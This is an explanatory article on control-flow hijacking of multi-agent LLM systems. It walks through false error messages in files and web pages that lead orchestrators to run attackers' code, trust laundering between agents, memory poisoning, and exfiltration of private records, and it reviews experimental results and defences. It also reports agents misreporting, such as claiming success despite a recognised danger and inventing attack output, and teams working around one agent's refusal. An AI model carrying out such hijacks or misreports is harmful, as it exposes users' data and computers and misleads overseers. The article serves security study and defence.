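# Control-Flow Hijacking of Multi-Agent LLM Systems

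## How multi-agent systems decide what to do next

Control-flow hijacking is an attack on systems in which several AI agents, each built on a large language model (LLM), work together on a task. The attacker puts text somewhere the system will read it, such as a web page, file or message, and the text causes the system to start agents or tools the user never asked for. At worst, the system sends out the user's private data or runs the attacker's program. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) introduced the attack and demonstrated it on three open-source frameworks. The attack works through the ordinary process these systems use to choose their next step, so it needs no bug in the usual sense.

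### One request, followed through

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a language model that can call tools, such as a browser, a file reader or a code runner. The model writes a request in a set format, and the surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result to the model as text. A multi-agent system divides a task among several agents that pass messages to one another. Usually one of them, the orchestrator, plans the task, chooses which agent acts next and reads the results. Its sub-agents do the separate parts of the task.

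Magentic-One, a system from Microsoft Research, has this structure, with an orchestrator and four sub-agents (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-One*, 2024). WebSurfer operates a browser, FileSurfer opens documents in a read-only viewer, Coder writes programs, and ComputerTerminal runs them. ComputerTerminal contains no language model and executes the code or shell commands it receives.

Suppose a user asks this system to summarise a report that was emailed as an attachment and saved to the disk. The orchestrator first lists the facts it has, the facts it must look up or work out, and some educated guesses. It then reads a short description of each sub-agent and drafts a plan in plain English, in which FileSurfer opens the report and the orchestrator then writes the summary. It tells FileSurfer to open the file. FileSurfer does so and replies with a description of what the viewer shows.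 The orchestrator sees from the reply that the document continues and asks for the next page. After a few rounds, it decides that the request is satisfied and writes the answer.

If the attachment is in a format that the viewer cannot display, FileSurfer reports the failure, and the orchestrator may respond by asking Coder to write a short conversion program and ComputerTerminal to run it. The user never mentioned running code, but would probably welcome the result. A system's control flow is the sequence of agents and tools it invokes. In this example, a single error report changed the control flow from reading a file to running code.

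### Three arrangements

Researchers have mostly studied three ways of settling who acts next, and AutoGen, Microsoft's open-source framework for building such systems, offers all of them.

The simplest method is a fixed rotation, or round robin, in which agents take turns in an order set by the developer. What an agent reads can change what it does with its turn, but not whose turn comes next. If the rotation includes a code runner, it will get its turn regardless of what earlier agents have read.

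A central orchestrator chooses which agent goes next instead of following the list. In AutoGen's version, according to Microsoft's reference pages, a language model receives the available roles and the conversation so far, and returns the name of the role that should go next. The choice therefore depends on everything in that conversation, including anything the sub-agents copied into it from outside.

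Magentic-One adds written records to the central orchestrator. An outer loop maintains a task ledger, which holds the facts, guesses and plan from the example above. An inner loop maintains a progress ledger, which the orchestrator fills in afresh each round by answering five questions:

- Is the request fully satisfied?
- Is the team looping or repeating itself?
- Is the work moving forward?
- Which agent should act next?
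- What instruction should that agent receive?

A counter goes up whenever the answers point to a loop or a stall. Once the counter passes a small threshold (at most two in the experiments by Fourney and colleagues), the orchestrator leaves the inner loop, analyzes what went wrong, revises the task ledger and starts again with a new plan. All the agents also clear their contexts. The designers treat the plan as a hint that neither the orchestrator nor the sub-agents have to follow exactly.

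Fourney and colleagues ran an experiment on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that take several steps and tools to answer. When they replaced the orchestrator with a simpler one that only picked the next speaker, performance fell by 31%. The simpler version lacked planning, loop detection and explicit instructions to the sub-agents as well as the ledgers, so the drop reflects the loss of all these features together.

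Microsoft's *AutoGen* page now directs new users to a successor, Microsoft Agent Framework, which keeps the ledger design. Microsoft's *Agent Framework's Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) announced in July that the design, under the name "magentic", was stable in both of the framework's programming languages. Developers set caps on the number of rounds, stalls and resets, but otherwise "Everything between the goal and the answer is the manager's call," according to the announcement.

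### What each agent sees of the others' work

According to Microsoft's documentation for the newer framework, the orchestrator in a group chat broadcasts the reply after each turn to all the other agents, so that each has the full conversation history before it acts. If FileSurfer quotes a paragraph from a hostile document in such a system, the agent that writes code also receives that paragraph.

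Coding assistants, by contrast, tend to give each agent a separate context. A widely used example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools and lets it start sub-agents. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the main agent decides when to delegate by comparing the task with a written description of each sub-agent. A sub-agent normally does not see the user's conversation or the files the main agent has read, and works from the main agent's summary of the job. It may read dozens of files, but only its final message returns to the main agent, according to Anthropic's developer guide. Sub-agents can start further sub-agents, down to five levels.

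Willison (2026), a programmer who follows these tools closely, noted in March that coding agents widely support the pattern. Codex, OpenAI's counterpart to Claude Code, enables it by default, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*. Codex delegates when a user or a project's instruction file calls for it. In ChatGPT Work, a related product, the highest setting allows delegation without a request, according to OpenAI's documentation.

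Separate contexts keep the main conversation short, but they also remove information that would help agents spot a trick. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, 2026) describes two such effects. The first is partial context. An agent that holds one fragment of the task cannot easily check whether a web address is the one the user meant, or whether a password belongs on the site asking for it. The second is "telephone-game drift", in which each agent summarises the previous agent's summary and qualifications are lost. In one of the paper's scenarios, the task of answering an email and checking its link is reduced, after three hand-offs, to entering the user's stored credentials.

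Anthropic evidently regards the reports that sub-agents return as a risk. Since version 2.1.210 (July 2026), Claude Code scans each sub-agent's final report before the main agent reads it, because the sub-agent may have read files or web pages that the user never reviewed, and text from them can contain instructions. The scan alters text that imitates the harness's own messages so that it reads as ordinary text, and adds a warning line when a report contains certain patterns, such as mentions of permission settings. It removes nothing, and Anthropic states that it does not determine whether the content is malicious. Any tool call that follows must still pass the session's permission checks.

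### Data, metadata and the value of adapting

Triedman and colleagues divide what agents send one another into data and metadata. Data is the content the user wanted, here the text of the attached report. Metadata is the operational information that steers the system, such as status reports, error messages and progress notes. Both "The file opened and this is page one" and "the viewer cannot read this format" are metadata.

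An orchestrator receives both status reports and document content as text, often in the same message. When FileSurfer relays an error, the error may have come from the operating system, or somebody may have typed a fake one into the document. Unless the developer has built a separate channel for genuine status reports, the orchestrator can judge only by the wording. Three of the five questions in Magentic-One's progress ledger are about how the work is going, and the other two are about which agent should act next and what instruction it should receive. The orchestrator answers all five from the task ledger and the conversation so far, so a false report can alter any of the answers. For example, it can make a finished task look unfinished, or make running a file look like the obvious way to read it.

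A system that stopped at the first error would be much harder for an attacker to steer, but also much less useful. The same logs from Magentic-One show how adapting to obstacles can help. When Fourney and colleagues removed Coder and ComputerTerminal from a task that called for running a program, the remaining agents had FileSurfer read the code and work out what it would have printed. In another test without FileSurfer, the team looked for an online PDF viewer. Nobody had planned either workaround. Users who want an answer will welcome this persistence, but an attacker can rely on it too. A team that looks for ways around real obstacles will also look for ways around invented ones, and the attacker can suggest a workaround along with the invented obstacle.

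Security researchers say a system has control-flow integrity when it follows only paths fixed by trusted information. A system that chooses its next agent by reading the last agent's report does not have this property by default.

### Injection, jailbreaking and the confused deputy

Several older terms are closely related to this one. Jailbreaking is an attack in which the user words a request to get output that the model's safety training should prevent. In direct prompt injection, the attacker also writes directly into the model's input, but the aim is to override the developer's instructions. The two overlap, and Malla and Siby list them as a single pattern.

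In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in content, such as a web page or an email, that the model reads while working for someone else. Triedman and colleagues credit the idea to 2023 work by Greshake and colleagues, and they distinguish their own attack by its target. Control-flow hijacking uses metadata to attack the coordination between agents rather than the reasoning of a single agent. The two attacks are more alike than this distinction suggests, since Triedman and colleagues' own example, a text file posing as a security error, also contains instructions about what to do next. The newer term draws attention to where the text ends up. The agent that reads the file may only report it accurately, and the damage follows from what the orchestrator does with the report.

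Computer security calls this kind of failure a "confused deputy", after Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Hardy told what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code, kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators gave it permission to write there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write to that directory.

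Hardy rejected the obvious fixes. Checking for the billing file's name would leave other sensitive files exposed, and banning writes to the whole directory would block people with a legitimate reason to write there. The fault, he argued, was that the compiler held authority from both the operators and the user but could not specify which it was using for a given action. He favoured capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and grant access to it. To have the compiler write to the billing file, the user would then have needed to supply a token for that file, which the user did not have.

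An orchestrator is in much the same position as Hardy's compiler. It can start a code runner because the user's task may need one, but when it does so because of a sentence in a stranger's document, it uses the user's authority for the stranger's purpose. By then the sentence has passed through a sub-agent. Triedman and colleagues call this laundering, because the attacker's request now looks like the output of a trusted agent. A better design could have bound together the file name and the permission that Hardy's compiler received separately, but a language model receives one stretch of text, and nothing in the text itself reliably marks who wrote which part.

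### Who attacks whom, and with what

Most work on the subject makes roughly the same assumptions. The user is the victim. Every agent is benign, meaning that the attacker has neither planted nor altered it. The attacker cannot talk to the system and controls only something the system will read, such as a web page, a forum post, or, under a stronger assumption, a file already on the user's device. In an example from Triedman and colleagues, a user who wants IT advice asks for a summary of a web forum where one post is malicious.

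Malla and Siby adopt the same limits. Their attacker cannot touch the agents' code, tools or standing instructions. They contrast this with earlier attacks on multi-agent systems that assumed either inside knowledge of the team's roles and tools or a hostile agent already in the team. Anyone can post on a forum, so far more people could carry out an attack that needs only a post than one that needs a copy of the system's design.

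The attacker usually wants either the user's data or control of the computer. The standard laboratory test for control is a reverse shell, a connection that the victim's computer opens to the attacker's and that lets the attacker run commands on the victim's computer. The attacker can then install malware, copy or delete files, or use the computer to attack others.

Many developers run their agents inside a container, an isolated compartment with its own file system. A properly configured container keeps hijacked code away from the rest of the computer. It does not protect what the user has put inside for the agents to work with, which Triedman and colleagues say may include passwords, calendars, emails, local files and logged-in web sessions. An agent that can read a mailbox and reach the internet can still send out the emails from inside the container. Anything the agents produce there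 is also suspect.

A container around the whole system also does not separate one agent from another. In OpenAI's interface for building agents, a main agent can start sub-agents, and all of them share one environment and file system. Sub-agents also inherit the external tools that the developer has connected and the credentials for those tools. A sub-agent created to read one untrusted document can therefore have the same credentials as the main agent, unless the developer restricts those tools for the whole session.

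## How a hijack works, step by step

Triedman and colleagues define control-flow hijacking with a graph and a list. The multi-agent system is a directed graph, *G* = (*V*, *E*), in which *V* is the set of agents and *E* the set of arrows between them. An arrow from the orchestrator to FileSurfer, for instance, means that the orchestrator can call FileSurfer. A run of the system produces an action trace, the ordered list of what the agents did:

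*T* = (*a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ)

Each action is a single step, such as opening a document or choosing who goes next. An attack is an input that the system reads at some step *k* and that replaces the rest of the trace:

*T′* = (*a*₁, …, *a*ₖ, *b*ₖ₊₁, …, *b*ₘ)

The system starts on the user's job, reads something, and from then on takes the *b* actions, which serve the attacker.

The attacker adds no agents or arrows to the graph, so every call in the new part of the trace can be one that the developer allowed. The new part may also include the actions the user expected, in which case the user still gets an answer and has little reason to look further.

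One difficulty with the definition is that an orchestrator has no fixed trace to replace. "The rest" can only mean what the system would probably have done otherwise, and a genuine error changes that too. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) offers a stricter test, control-flow integrity, which lets outside data select among the paths fixed by trusted information but not add another. Magentic-One fails this test whenever it rewrites its plan because of something in a document, even if the document contains no attack, and a hijack exploits this ability to rewrite the plan.

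### A false error, followed through

Suppose the user again asks Magentic-One to summarise an emailed attachment, but this time an attacker wrote the file. It is a program that starts with text imitating an error message. According to the message, the contents can be read only by running the file. When run, the program opens a reverse shell.

At the start, the orchestrator has the user's request, the file's location and a description of each sub-agent. It treats the user as trusted, which is reasonable, and instructs FileSurfer to open the file, as it would with a harmless one.

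FileSurfer has been told to open the file and describe its contents. It relies on its viewer, which has displayed the file correctly. The text looks like an error and a remedy, so FileSurfer reports both, which is reasonable because a file reader should report errors. FileSurfer has not followed the attacker's instructions, and could not run the program if it tried. But its report may leave out the crucial fact that the error was part of the document and did not come from the viewer.

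The orchestrator has the request, its plan and FileSurfer's report, but it has not seen the file. It trusts FileSurfer because FileSurfer is part of the team and its error reports are usually genuine. When the orchestrator fills in the progress ledger, the request is unsatisfied and work has stalled. The report suggests running the file, which ComputerTerminal can do. Running a file to get its contents is unusual but not absurd, since self-extracting archives work that way. The alternative is to tell the user that the task failed, so the orchestrator instructs ComputerTerminal to run the file.

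ComputerTerminal receives only the command, and it contains no language model that could check whether the command is suspicious. It is designed to run the orchestrator's commands, so it runs the file, which gives the attacker a connection to the computer. If the program also prints a plausible document, the orchestrator can summarise it, and the user receives what looks like a normal answer.

The orchestrator might instead ask Coder to write a short script that runs the file and captures its output. Coder would receive a routine request from another agent, and the script would contain nothing harmful, because the harmful code is in the file, which Coder may never have read.

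Triedman and colleagues found that hijacks could succeed even when individual agents refused to perform harmful actions. The design of Magentic-One suggests how. The orchestrator can treat a refusal as another obstacle, and after enough obstacles it makes a new plan. The agents then clear their contexts, so an agent's warning is lost unless the orchestrator has copied it into the task ledger.

### How laundering raises trust

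In the example, the attacker's text became more credible as it moved between agents. It started as text from an unknown source in a file, FileSurfer reported it as a finding, and the orchestrator then sent it to ComputerTerminal as an order. Each agent judged the text by its latest sender without checking whether it was trustworthy.

Peters-Gill and colleagues isolated this effect by giving every agent its own protection against injection. They used CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025. CaMeL splits an agent into two models. A planning model reads the user's instruction and writes a short program containing all the tool calls, without access to what the tools return. A second model processes the returned data but cannot call tools. Text in a database therefore cannot change the plan of the agent that retrieves it.

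Their system had an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent. They asked it to send Julie a summary of all the job applicants on Slack, and planted an instruction in the database to send the applicants' data to an outside email address. The attack then went as follows:

1. The database agent ran its query as planned and returned the records, with the planted instruction among them.
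2. The orchestrator also kept to its plan. Its program had the second model summarise the records, then inserted the summary into a sentence telling the notification agent to send it to Julie.
3. The notification agent received that sentence as its user's instruction. Its planning model read the whole of it, including the planted text, and wrote a program with two calls in place of one.
4. Julie got her Slack message, and the outsider got an email with the applicants' data.

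The first two agents made the same tool calls they would have made without the attack. The damage came from step 2, where the orchestrator put data into the channel reserved for instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering and conclude that information should not gain trust merely by crossing from one agent to another.

The receiving agent has little reason to object. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever sends them an instruction, and a sub-agent usually gets its instructions from another agent. It also describes a variant for systems that let agents start new ones, in which an agent without a permission creates an agent that has it and delegates the forbidden action to the new agent.

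A hijack can exploit permissions in the same way as trust. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who authorises an orchestrator to summarise invoices from an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance sub-agent without specifying that the job was read-only, and the sub-agent calls the payment tool with a valid credential. The payment service can confirm who is calling, but it cannot detect that the payment began with a stranger's email and exceeded what the user had authorised. Hardy's compiler held all the authority itself, whereas here the authority is spread over several agents and services, none of which has the full history of the request.

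### Web pages, images and messages

A hijack that starts from a web page can take a shorter route. *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025), a set of demonstrations by the security company Trail of Bits, includes one for Google's Agent Development Kit. The user asks for a summary of a web page, and the orchestrator passes the job to a web-surfing agent. Text on the page causes that agent to hand over directly to the code-running agent, which executes the attacker's program.

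In this arrangement the graph has an arrow from the web agent to the code agent, so the orchestrator has no report to weigh before the code runs. The web agent also acts on the page's instruction itself, which FileSurfer did not do. However, the attacker has the extra problem of delivering the code, because a malicious attachment is already on the disk, while code on a web page has to travel through the agents' messages or the agents have to fetch it from somewhere.

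The page itself does not have to be malicious. In another of the company's demonstrations, the instruction is in the web address, after the # sign that browsers normally use to jump to part of a page. A user could paste such a link without examining it. A model in the demonstration system checked inputs from the web for attacks, but it did not check the address, so the attack succeeded.

Images and recordings usually add a conversion step, since agents that exchange text can pass the contents to the orchestrator only as a description or transcript. Words printed in a picture or spoken in a recording then become ordinary sentences in a sub-agent's report, and from there the attack proceeds as it does with the false error. Trail of Bits notes that the original attacks worked across different media. Conversion probably makes long programs unreliable, since one wrong character can break them,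 so an attacker would do better with a short instruction that points to a program stored elsewhere. QR codes and alt text (the written description attached to an image on a web page) can also hold text that a person looking at the picture would miss.

An attack that arrives in another agent's message comes from a sender the receiver already trusts. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes several ways a compromised agent can affect the next one. In response poisoning, the agent's answer contains instructions for the receiver. In format mimicry, the agent makes its answer look like a system-level message, a kind of imitation that Claude Code's scan of sub-agent reports is meant to neutralise. An agent can also produce so much text that the receiver's standing instructions fall out of its context window, or request subtasks from agents outside the intended chain.

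The message may come from the agent's own saved memory. Trail of Bits built a web-surfing agent that could save user preferences. A first page caused it to store a false preference for passing any code it found to the code-running agent without asking. When the user later requested a different page, which contained code, the agent followed the stored preference. The action trace therefore changed well after the agent read the malicious page, and someone investigating only the second page would have missed the cause. In a related demonstration, the untrusted content came from the system itself, when the code-running agent created and served a web page that the web agent then visited.

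Trail of Bits wrote both the vulnerable systems and the attacks, so these demonstrations show that the routes exist but give little evidence of how often real systems allow them.

### When the goal is data

An attacker can steal data without an agent that runs code if the system has one agent that can reach private data and another that can send something out. Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *OMNI-LEAK*, using an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent that sends emails. The database had a public table of employee information and a private one that included social security numbers. Access controls let the database agent see the private table only when a privileged user was asking. If an attacker without privileges questioned the system directly, the agent could not retrieve the numbers or even discover that the private table existed.

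The attacker instead puts text in a public record, in the field for a department's name. Later, a privileged user asks a harmless question, such as which department Mark works in. The database agent reads the planted text while looking up the answer, and it now has the user's access to the private table. It retrieves the social security numbers, includes them in its reply, and adds that someone must send them to a certain address. The orchestrator treats this as the next step and tells the notification agent to send the email.

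The database agent has no information about the notification agent, since only the orchestrator has a view of the whole team. The planted text must therefore make the database agent fetch the data and write a reply that gets the orchestrator to send it. Some attacks presented the transfer as a step required before the user's question could be answered, much like the false error. Others presented it as an audit requirement or as part of a mandatory reply format.

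Naik and colleagues also found a case in which rewording helped the attacker. Claude Sonnet 4 withstood every attack when it filled all the roles in this system, and it often identified the planted text as suspicious. When GPT-4.1-mini ran the sub-agents instead, some attacks succeeded even though Claude Sonnet 4 remained the orchestrator, because the weaker model had paraphrased the planted instruction in a way that hid its purpose. An orchestrator's ability to recognise attacks helps little if it sees only a sub-agent's paraphrase.

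Every tool in this attack works as designed. The email tool sends an email, and the database tool answers a query. The theft results from how the tools are combined and who receives the email.

### Is it a separate kind of attack?

Triedman and colleagues distinguish attacks on coordination from indirect prompt injection. Their main evidence is that the coordination attacks succeeded even when the individual agents were not susceptible to injection.

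Most later work accepts the discovery but does not separate control-flow hijacking from prompt injection. Trail of Bits calls the attack a variant of prompt injection aimed at control flow. Naik and colleagues describe their attack as a single indirect prompt injection that compromises several agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues use the name "control-flow hijacking", but explain it as prompt injection that crosses agent boundaries.

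Classification schemes also vary. According to Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), the company's 2025 list classed "flow manipulation" as a failure new to agentic systems and cross-domain prompt injection, Microsoft's term for indirect prompt injection, as an older failure that agents make worse. *FlowSteer* (2026) lists control-flow hijacking through untrusted content separately in a survey of multi-agent attacks. The attack introduced in that paper instead uses the user's prompt to bias how the planner divides the work before any agent has started.

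Paul and Nandy take a position in between. They list the manipulation of an orchestrator's routing as a form of prompt injection, but maintain that the failure "cannot occur in single-model systems". In their example, a tool's output causes a compliance agent to approve everything, and the orchestrator forwards the approval without checking it. This relay requires more than one agent, but an attacker can produce the outcome with just one. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, describe an attack on Claude Code in which a prompt hidden in a code file made the agent read secret keys and send them out through a network command that needed no approval. The attacker chose the sequence of tools that a single agent used. Since single agents also have control flow, an attack on it is not enough to define a new category.

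The finding that individual agents resist injection can also be read differently. FileSurfer resists only in the sense that it reports the false error without acting on it, and the orchestrator still follows the planted instruction. If the same orchestrator would have rejected the text when reading the file itself, its resistance depends on who the text appears to come from. This makes laundering a powerful way to deliver an injection, and the later paper's description fits most of the known cases better than the original one.

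An attacker could plant a document that contains only a false status report and no instruction, leaving the orchestrator to choose to run the file without being told to. A filter that looks for commands would find none, and training a model to ignore commands in documents would not help. The attack would rely on the system's tendency to keep trying to complete its task. Most published examples combine a false report with a suggested action, so it is unclear how well a false report alone would work.

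Because hijacking is more than injection, only a test of the whole system would reveal the vulnerability. If developers exposed each agent to hostile text separately, FileSurfer would pass, and the test would not apply to ComputerTerminal, which has no model. Yet the two agents, combined with an orchestrator, can run an attacker's program.

The attack's name has less bearing on whether better-trained models would solve the problem. Christodorescu and colleagues expect that persistent attackers will always get around defences that rely on a model to separate instructions from data. They argue for treating the model as untrusted even in a single agent, with the surrounding software enforcing the limits. Trail of Bits reaches a similar conclusion for teams of agents, and wants the checks in the orchestration layer because an attacker can manipulate any one agent into misreporting its own security.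 Someone who accepts these arguments would look for defences outside the model, whatever the attack is called.

The name matters more for defences that already work on single agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran Naik and colleagues' attack against agents that each had CaMeL, and it failed in all five trials because planted text could no longer make the database agent add a query for private data. The job-applicant attack got past the same protection because it only needed the database agent to do its normal work and the orchestrator to pass on the result. A developer who treats both attacks as ordinary injection and protects each agent separately would stop the theft of the social security numbers but not the theft of the applicants' data.

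## Experiments on open-source frameworks

Triedman and colleagues at Cornell Tech were the first to measure how often control-flow hijacking works, in a paper published at the 2025 Conference on Language Modeling. They attacked systems built with three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. They ran AutoGen with each of its three arrangements: the fixed rotation, an orchestrator called Selector that only picks the next speaker, and Magentic-One, which keeps ledgers. In CrewAI, a central agent assigns subtasks and collects the answers. MetaGPT gives its agents the roles of people in a software company.

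Each system ran on one of four 2024 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and models from Google's Gemini family. Those models are now old, so the attack success rates don't estimate today's risk. More recent work suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026), which tested false claims rather than code execution, the harm from a corrupted sub-agent nearly disappeared when the sub-agent was as capable as its orchestrator.

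For each pairing of model and orchestrator, Triedman and colleagues combined two user requests with three templates for the false error and ran each combination ten times. The resulting 60 runs are enough to distinguish a system on which the attack usually succeeds from one on which it usually fails, but not to rank systems with similar scores. With 35 successes in 60 runs, or 58%, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 70%. Because the runs repeat only six combinations of request and template, they show how consistently the attack succeeds with a particular text, but give much less information about how a system would handle a differently worded error.

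### What counted as a success

Triedman and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the system executed the attacker's code, not if an agent just agreed or planned to run it. A reverse shell suits this test because the connection leaves evidence that doesn't depend on what the agents write.

Judging by the agents' own messages would have been less reliable, because someone reading only the transcript could record a break-in that never happened. *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI* (Nguyen and Husain, 2025) describes "hallucinated compliance", in which models made up the output of a successful attack instead of refusing the attack or carrying it out.

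Counting executions gives a fair estimate of how often attacks succeed, but it is a poor way to tell how often a model recognised the danger. An attack can also fail because an agent miscopies a line of code, fails to load a page or runs out of turns.

A rate per run can also understate the risk from an attacker who gets several tries. An attacker who puts a malicious page on the web gets another try each time someone's agents visit it. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first released in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives some idea of the difference, though it tested a single agent rather than a team. Across five harmful tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25 attempts at each attack.

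The rise from 57% to 80% is smaller than it would be if every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, because at least one of 25 attempts would then almost always succeed. This means that some attacks kept failing while others worked nearly every time. Applying the average rate to repeated attempts would therefore exaggerate the danger for some tasks, and the average doesn't show which ones.

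### Results for web pages, files and images

When GPT-4o ran the agents, attacks through web pages led the system to execute the attacker's code in 58% to 90% of runs, depending on the orchestrator. Some pairings of model and orchestrator reached 100%. Chance doesn't easily explain the gap between 58% and 90% at 60 runs each, so the software around a model evidently affects how often the attack succeeds against the same model.

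These figures come from a version of the attack that Triedman and colleagues call a web redirect. The page the user asks about directs the agents to a second page, which contains the code, so the first page only needs to include a believable reason to go there. In the single-page version, one page contains both the false error and the code, and the agents must extract the code and pass it along unchanged.

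In the local-file version, the harmful program is already on the user's disk. Averaging the results for the individual models gives success rates under the three AutoGen orchestrators of 58%, 64% and 58% for local files, and 67%, 70% and 77% for web redirects. The published averages show local files as more successful than web redirects on AutoGen, apparently because two columns were swapped. The same error affects the paper's summary range of 45–64%.

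The correction matters because more people can plant a web page than can get a file onto the victim's computer. On the corrected figures, the web-page attack is both easier to mount and more often successful. The size of the advantage is less certain. The 19-point gap under one orchestrator is far larger than chance would normally produce, but the 6-point gap under another could easily be noise.

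All three AutoGen arrangements, including the fixed rotation, had average redirect rates between 67% and 77%. The attack therefore does not require an orchestrator that can be manipulated into calling a code runner. If the code runner gets a turn anyway, the attacker only has to influence what the other agents pass to it. In these tests, replacing an adaptive orchestrator with a fixed order that still included the code runner would have done little to prevent the attack.

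Triedman and colleagues also hid attacks in images. On CrewAI, they changed the goal from running code to stealing data, and the attack got sensitive data out of a container.

Trail of Bits demonstrated that the basic web attack also works on a framework outside the original study. Its engineers used several malicious websites, ranging from blatant to subtle, but published no success rates.

One of their demonstrations steals data while avoiding some of the difficulty of delivering a finished program. It begins with a planted preference, as in the company's memory attack. A second page then loads medical records into the web agent's context, and a third contains a deliberately incomplete program. The web agent fills the gap with the medical records and sends the result to the code-running agent, which transmits the records by executing it. The attacker therefore doesn't have to write the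 sensitive part of the program or know what it will contain.

### How much depends on the framework

The spread from 58% to 90% with one model could mean that some frameworks are safer than others. Nguyen and Husain compared AutoGen and CrewAI more directly by building the same system in both. The system imitated a university's information service, with an orchestrator, six specialist agents, a database of invented student records, web search and a tool for running Python code. They ran each of 13 test prompts once with every combination of five models and the two frameworks, 130 tests in total.

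The AutoGen version refused 34 of its 65 tests (52.3%), and the CrewAI version refused 20 (30.8%). Refusal rates differed much less between models than between frameworks. Amazon's Nova Pro refused most often, in 12 of 26 tests, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and xAI's Grok 2 refused least often, in 10 each. Grok 2 refused only 2 of 13 tests on CrewAI, so it must have refused 8 of 13 on AutoGen.

The gap may be partly due to how the two versions passed work along. In the AutoGen version, specialists could pass requests directly to each other, and each handoff included the entire conversation. In the CrewAI version, the orchestrator kept control and sent out subtasks. An agent with the full conversation has a better chance of noticing what a request is for. This would fit the problem of partial context that Malla and Siby describe, but Nguyen and Husain's comparison changes several features at once,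 so it cannot confirm the explanation. Earlier tests by Unit 42, the Palo Alto Networks research group whose method Nguyen and Husain extended, had found most weaknesses in both frameworks.

These refusal rates don't measure how often the agents were hijacked. In most of the tests the hostile text came from the user, and seven tests only tried to extract information about the agents, their instructions or their tools. Just one test hid instructions in outside content, a news item that told the agents to send their conversation to the attacker. Another test, included as a baseline, requested legitimate student data, which a secure system could reasonably provide. The overall refusal rate was 41.5%, but the remaining responses include answers to the legitimate request and cases in which a model invented its output. Nguyen and Husain therefore overstate the result when they conclude from this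 rate that more than half of the malicious prompts succeeded.

The comparison is more useful as evidence that a model's willingness to refuse depends heavily on the system around it. A model that refuses a harmful request in one framework may accept it in another.

### Three failures in the logs

Detecting an attack protects a multi-agent system only if the detection changes what the system does next. In one run logged in the Cornell Tech experiments, an agent recognised the danger but still reported success. The model's safety training had worked to the extent that the model identified the threat. However, an orchestrator uses reports mainly to check whether a step is finished, and this report gave it no reason to stop.

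In another run, one agent refused and a different agent worked around the refusal. The planted text in that run came from an ordinary injection template, not a false error. The run is good evidence that a team can override one agent's refusal, but it counts against a neat division between injection, which safe agents supposedly withstand, and hijacking, which they do not.

In the third failure, the system explored its surroundings without being asked to and found the attacker's harmful file by itself. Such runs make the success rates harder to interpret, because a system that searches a directory and executes what it finds might have done so without any false error. To measure the effect of the false error, one would need to know how often the same system runs the same file when no error accompanies it.

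The logs establish that each failure is possible, but not how common it is. They are still the most distinctive evidence in the study, because the failures in the first two depend on one agent's judgment being lost in the interaction between several agents, which a success rate alone cannot show.

### Does injection fail where hijacking works?

Triedman and colleagues' claim that hijacking succeeds even when the individual agents withstand injection depends on how they tested those agents' resistance.

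The GPT-4o results support the claim best. Direct requests for the same harmful act succeeded 0% of the time, compared with 58% to 90% for the web redirect. GPT-4o refused 72% of the direct requests, and the other 28% failed without a refusal, so refusals explain only part of the 0% success rate. Even so, the difference is very large, and GPT-4o usually refused direct requests for an act that the team of agents carried out when a web page supplied a pretext.

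The Gemini models often complied with direct requests, so a successful hijack of a Gemini team is much weaker evidence that safe agents can form an unsafe system. That argument rests mainly on the GPT-4o results. The Gemini hijacks still show a security hole, since an attacker should not be able to get anything from the system through a web page.

A direct request is also a poor substitute for an injection, because it comes from the user and is undisguised. For a closer comparison, Triedman and colleagues used three known injection templates, including ones from the benchmarks AgentDojo and InjecAgent. Nguyen and Husain cite success rates against the older GPT-4 of 47.69% for AgentDojo and 24–47% for InjecAgent, so these attacks worked fairly often when they were new. By the time Triedman and colleagues used them, however, the templates were public, and model developers could have trained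 against them. The researchers also report no injection baseline for Selector, one of the AutoGen arrangements.

More importantly, nobody had adapted the templates to the systems under test, whereas Triedman and colleagues designed the false errors for teams of agents. CAISI's work shows how much adaptation can matter. Its staff tested an agent built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to planted instructions. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI staff and testers from the UK AI Security Institute then used some of AgentDojo's simulated office tasks to write new attacks for this model. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on office tasks they had held back for the final test. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other settings (travel, banking and Slack).

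Better wording alone raised the attack success rate against a single agent by 70 points, which is about as large as the gap that Triedman and colleagues attribute to the difference between injection and hijacking. If a tester had stopped at 11%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have seemed fairly safe from injection, and a later successful attack on a multi-agent system built on it would have seemed to show a weakness specific to such systems.

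CAISI also tested an attack goal very close to Cornell Tech's. Its staff gave the agent a command line in a container that simulated the user's computer, and planted instructions to download a program from an untrusted address and run it. This was among the tasks with a high success rate. A single agent with the right tools could thus be led to run an attacker's program without an orchestrator or sub-agent to make the request look legitimate.

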